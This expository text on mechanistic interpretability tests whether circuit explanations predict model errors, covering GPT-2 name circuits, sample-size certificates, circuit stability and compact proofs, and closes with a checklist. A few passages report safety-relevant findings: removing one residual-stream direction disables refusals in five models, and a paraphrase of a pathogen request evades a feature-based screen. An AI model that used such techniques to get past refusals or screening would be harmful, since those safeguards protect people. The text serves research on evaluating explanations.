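*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, for naming the indirect object of a sentence. The circuit finds the names in the text, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the remaining one. This rule should therefore fail if both names appear twice, as in "Anna and Paul went to the market. Anna was tired. Paul gave a ticket to".

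Repeating both names raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. In a control, the same extra sentence contained the giver's name instead, so Paul appeared three times and Anna once. The model then preferred the wrong name on only 0.4% of prompts, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase.

The weakness was real but smaller than predicted, as with the lookahead rule for addition. If the model discarded both names, it would have no basis for choosing between them. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one, for the whole model and for the circuit alone.

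| Prompt | Written rule predicts | Circuit alone | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the giver's name repeats | right name | 3.12 | 3.48 |
| Both names appear twice | no clear answer | 2.72 | 2.12 |
| Right name appears three times, giver's name twice | wrong name | 3.17 | 1.23 |

Log-odds of 2.12 correspond to a probability of about 89% for the right name. The circuit alone hardly suffered, but only because of how researchers isolate it. They replace the activity on every path outside the circuit with an average, so the heads that detect repeated names could respond only to the giver's name. The circuit therefore always suppressed that name, which is the wrong answer. Someone who tested the isolated circuit would have predicted almost no weakness, even though the written rule implies complete failure.

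### The common procedure and its controls

These cases follow much the same steps:

1. Find a component or rule that the model relies on for a task.
2. Look for something else that activates the component, or for a condition that the rule takes for granted.
3. Change an input to include that trigger or break that condition, and work out the right answer again.
4. Predict the model's mistake.
5. Run the test alongside changes of the same size that should not cause the mistake.

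The control has to match the kind of change made to the input. For "@@", the controls were other two-character strings in the same places. For the image patches, the control was a patch of random noise, which shows whether a patch works merely by covering the original object. If the researchers choose the best of four corners for the real patch, they should do the same for the noise, so that both have four chances to succeed.

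A second check is whether the component reacted as expected. Gurnee and colleagues saw the heads shift their attention to "@@". In the name task, the researchers found that some heads also attended to the second mention of the right name, a behaviour their analysis of ordinary prompts had not covered. They acknowledged that they did not fully understand why their examples worked.

### Prediction or guided search?

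The repeated names came closest to being predicted from a mechanism, since the rule implied the weakness and a matched control ruled out the obvious alternative explanation. But the researchers conceded that someone could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit. Finding the image patches was more like a guided search. Carter and colleagues browsed the maps for promising patterns, and they stress that not every comparison between labels reveals one. Their success rate of two in five therefore describes selected patches, not the share of ideas from the maps that work. They note that patches optimised by computer are far more reliable, much as optimised images excite single units more strongly than photographs do.

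The researchers chose "@@" from the heads' behaviour in code before testing it on prose, but they found the other damaging strings by trying them. A computer could have found "@@" without any knowledge of the heads by trying every pair of a keyboard's 94 printable characters, since there are only 8,836. But a search on one passage would not have suggested that the same string would distort a direct comparison of lengths.

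A fairer test of the method would first rank all 8,836 pairs by how strongly they attract the counting heads in code. Researchers could publish this ranking before inserting the pairs into wrapped prose. They could also ask programmers who know nothing about the heads to guess which pairs will cause trouble. Many would probably suggest code delimiters, so the ranking would have to beat both their guesses and random strings.

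## Checking an explanation before relying on it

Researchers can show that a network has a weakness by finding a heuristic inside it and confirming an error the heuristic predicts, but a search that finds no heuristic may have missed one. KataGo was vulnerable to rings before anyone thought to look for them, and a search limited to ordinary inputs could easily miss a vestigial circuit.

Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no circuit for deception. Such a circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state exactly what they searched, for instance only the components with the top 10% of influence scores. Even then, rare failures may be hard to predict, because a component that matters on one input in ten thousand has little influence on average and is unlikely to make the top 10%.

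The usual way to check an explanation based on a circuit is to measure how well the circuit performs the task on its own. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. The unexplained part may include whatever causes the model's mistakes.

### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce both a model's right answers and its errors. Their main case was GPT-2 small choosing which of two names is the indirect object of a sentence. It chose the wrong name for 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors, so they measured agreement separately on the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong.

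| How researchers found the circuit | Model's right answers reproduced | Model's errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (automatic search) | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (automatic search) | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (automatic search) | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of the model's errors. The circuits reproduced fewer because they mostly do the task correctly, even on prompts where the model does not.

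All three search programs were designed to match the model's full output, including its errors, but errors made up only about 1% of their examples. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in ACDC's search, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Over 100,000 prompts, that change would reproduce about 245 more of the model's errors but about 7,600 fewer of its right answers.

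Restoring parts that the circuit had left out worked much better. The researchers started with the circuit found by hand and added 63 combinations of an attention head and a position in the sentence, chosen to reproduce more errors while losing few right answers. On 26,000 new prompts, this raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on right answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding random combinations of the same kind reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors. Pushing every answer slightly towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%, with the same drop in agreement on right answers. The chosen heads must therefore help determine which prompts the model gets wrong.

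Many of these errors depended on the object in the sentence. Whether Paul gives someone a bone or a snack does not affect the right answer, but some of the restored heads read that word and change the signals that later heads use to determine which name to avoid. The researchers replaced what those heads read with what they would have read if the object had been "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, but it does not show which property of the objects matters.

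Leaving out these heads matters little for explaining how the model usually succeeds, but a great deal for predicting its failures. The published circuit gives a reader reason to try prompts that repeat both names, but no reason to suspect the word "bone". A good next test would be to rank objects by their effect on the restored heads, then predict which ones will cause errors in new sentences.

The gap was smaller in some other tasks. When the task was to complete a Python function's documentation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of right answers. In multiple-choice science questions, some of the gap arose because errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can reverse. One Llama circuit reproduced 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the right answers that were as close as the errors. In the name task, a gap remained even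 after the researchers matched prompts by how close the answers were.

### What it costs to establish a claim

A circuit that passes this test for one model may be wrong for another that is just as accurate. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to report whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s, and all 30 were always right. The smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Three language models from the Qwen2.5 family also differed. All three recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy, but one needed two attention heads to carry the answer and the others needed three. A set of heads counted as carrying the answer if swapping in its activity from another prompt produced that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time.

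He and colleagues also worked out which claims of this kind experiments can settle, and how many experiments it takes:

average number of experiments ≥ log(1/α) / D*

Here the researcher accepts a risk α of asserting a false claim. D* is the average evidence that one experiment provides against the closest rival when the researcher chooses the most informative mix of experiments. The closest rival is the network hardest to distinguish from the real one among those for which the claim is false.

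If D* is zero, the real network and a rival give the same results in every available experiment, so more data cannot tell them apart. For example, a network's answers for 1901 to 2099 cannot show whether it follows the full Gregorian leap-year rule or only divides by 4. Recording activity inside the network can resolve such cases. He and colleagues built two small networks with identical outputs, and recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 between them in about 17 trials.

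Suppose the claim is that swapping certain heads works more than 90% of the time, and the researcher accepts a 5% risk of error. The formula requires at least 180 swaps if the true rate is 95%, but about 5,200 if it is 91%, because 91% is much harder to distinguish from 90%. The required number of swaps grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and 90%.

Researchers often score many candidate circuits on a fixed batch of prompts and report the best. The best score is probably partly luck. In tests on six GPT-2 models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, this procedure still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

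He and colleagues then audited seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each audit, they registered the claims, the candidate sets of heads and the expected range for the number of experiments. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and for 89% of those, the number of experiments fell within the registered range.

Ruling something out can take many more interventions than finding it. To show that a few heads are enough, a researcher needs only one set that works. Showing that no smaller set is enough requires testing every smaller set, and ruling out every pair of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. Removing a single direction from the residual stream stops five of the models from refusing most harmful requests, and 120 to 200 interventions were enough to certify this serious weakness.

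These certificates cover only inputs like the ones tested. The researchers drew their prompts from fixed templates, so a certificate for sentences that repeat one name does not apply to sentences that repeat both. A certificate also identifies where the model carries the answer, but not what rule produced it.

### When almost any rule fits

A certificate is only as informative as the claim it certifies. Sutter and colleagues used flexible transformations to match an algorithm to untrained language models, and every swap worked. Under the formula above, 29 swaps would be enough to certify a success rate of more than 90%, although the networks had learned nothing.

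The proof that flexible transformations can fit almost any rule assumes that every input leaves a different internal state at each layer, and that each layer has, for every possible answer, a state that produces it. A flexible enough transformation can then identify the input from the state and substitute a state that gives whatever answer the proposed rule requires. Because this is an extreme form of overfitting, the proof does not guarantee that researchers could learn such a transformation from limited data.

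Researchers can learn something from how flexible a transformation must be to fit well. Sutter and colleagues followed one Pythia model through training on the name task. Their most flexible transformation fitted almost perfectly at every stage, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Simpler transformations fitted perfectly only later in training. A simple transformation that starts to fit well as the model learns the task is therefore better evidence for an explanation than a flexible one that fits perfectly from the start.

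### Changing the examples

The circuit that a search returns can also depend on the examples a researcher happened to use. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by repeating the search 1,000 times. Each time, they drop every example with probability *p*, and they keep only the components that the search selects in more than a share *τ* of the runs. With 99.9% confidence, the resulting circuit would stay the same if someone added, removed or swapped up to *r* examples:

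*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down

Their usual settings for images, *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, give a guarantee against one change (*r* = 1). With the same *τ*, a guarantee against 59 changes requires dropping 99% of the examples in each run, which works only for large collections.

The stable circuits were smaller and looked more sensible. For digital watches, the components kept in the circuit responded to dials and watch faces, while many of those dropped responded to hands and wrists. The stable circuits also recognised their classes better when Anani and colleagues switched off everything outside the circuit. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the stable circuits reached 94% accuracy, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network.

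Anani and colleagues see this as evidence that stable circuits capture the real concept. But if a circuit is right on 94% of the images and the network on 7%, the two must disagree on at least 87%, so the circuit cannot explain most of the network's mistakes. The 94% figure also overstates the circuit's accuracy, because the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A circuit that answered "digital watch" to every picture would have scored 100%. Researchers looking for failures should also study the components dropped from the circuit, since a network that responds to wrists may classify a bare arm as a watch.

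Rewording a single input can also change an explanation. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied explanations based on the most active features in sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which stand in for parts of a model. They compared the top 20 features before and after a paraphrase, in models from five families. Replacing one word with a synonym left roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 in place, depending on the model and the type of stand-in, while rephrasing the whole sentence left about 5 to 14. In one example, paraphrasing a sentence about growing a pathogen changed its features to ones about workplace culture, so someone screening requests by their features would have let the paraphrase through.

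Some of this instability comes from the models. The underlying model changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful explanation should change when the computation does. Dictionary synonyms can also alter a sentence's meaning. A fairer test would use only paraphrases that leave the model's output the same. Ladner and Althoff also retrained GPT-2's autoencoder to withstand such changes. This lowered the proven upper bound on its error under those changes by about 90%, but they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features.

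### Turning an explanation into a proof

A mathematical proof can set an upper bound on how often a network fails, which no search for heuristics can do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer networks to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copy what they attend to.

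The network has 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all, but knowing the mechanism allows a much shorter proof of its accuracy. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers cannot push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. If the network gives the right answer for sequences such as 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30, it must also give the right answer for 12, 50, 7, 30.

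| Use of the mechanism | Operations needed | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| None: run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its separate paths and check each one | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The true accuracy is 99.92% in every row. The guarantees are lower because a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. The usual test of a circuit sets the omitted parts to their average, which can hide the mistakes they cause. Explanations that matched the network more closely gave higher guarantees for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

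A partial proof can also help find failures. In the second row, the proof leaves about 790,000 inputs unproven in an average network. All of the network's roughly 13,000 mistakes must be among them, so a tester could ignore the other 95% of inputs.

The method is far from working on large models. Small unexplained errors usually cancel out, but a proof that doesn't account for how they combine has to allow for the case where they all push towards the wrong answer. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a single attention head separately, and the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They expect the same problem in deeper networks, because there may be no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

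*A Toy Model of Universality* explained how small networks learn group operations, which are ways of combining things, such as modular addition. Another team found that explanation incomplete and proposed a different one. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both had missed much of the networks' structure. It offered a third explanation that covers both, and used proofs to check it. The proofs gave a useful guarantee for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the others turned out to work differently, so for those networks the failed proofs were a correct sign that the explanation did not apply.

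### A checklist

Few explanations of large models will come with a proof. Before using one to predict failures, researchers can still do the following:

1. Reproduce the model's errors. Collect mistakes that the model makes on its own and check whether the explanation leads to the same wrong answers. Report the result separately from agreement on right answers, and say how many errors there were. Zhang and colleagues left out two tasks because the test sets contained only seven and five, too few for a reliable estimate.
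2. Vary the data. Repeat the analysis with other examples, wordings and random seeds, and run it on an untrained network for comparison. Keep a record of the components that come and go, because some of them may cause errors.
3. State predictions beforehand. Write down which inputs should fail, what the wrong answers should be, and which similar inputs should be unaffected. Decide in advance how many tests to run and what result would count against the explanation.
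4. Compare with cheap behavioural tests. Give one group the explanation and another only the model's outputs, and let each choose the same number of test inputs. Barez and colleagues suggest a similar measure, which is how much more accurately people predict a model's behaviour with an explanation than without it. If the second group finds as many failures, the explanation may still be correct, but for finding failures it was not worth the extra work.
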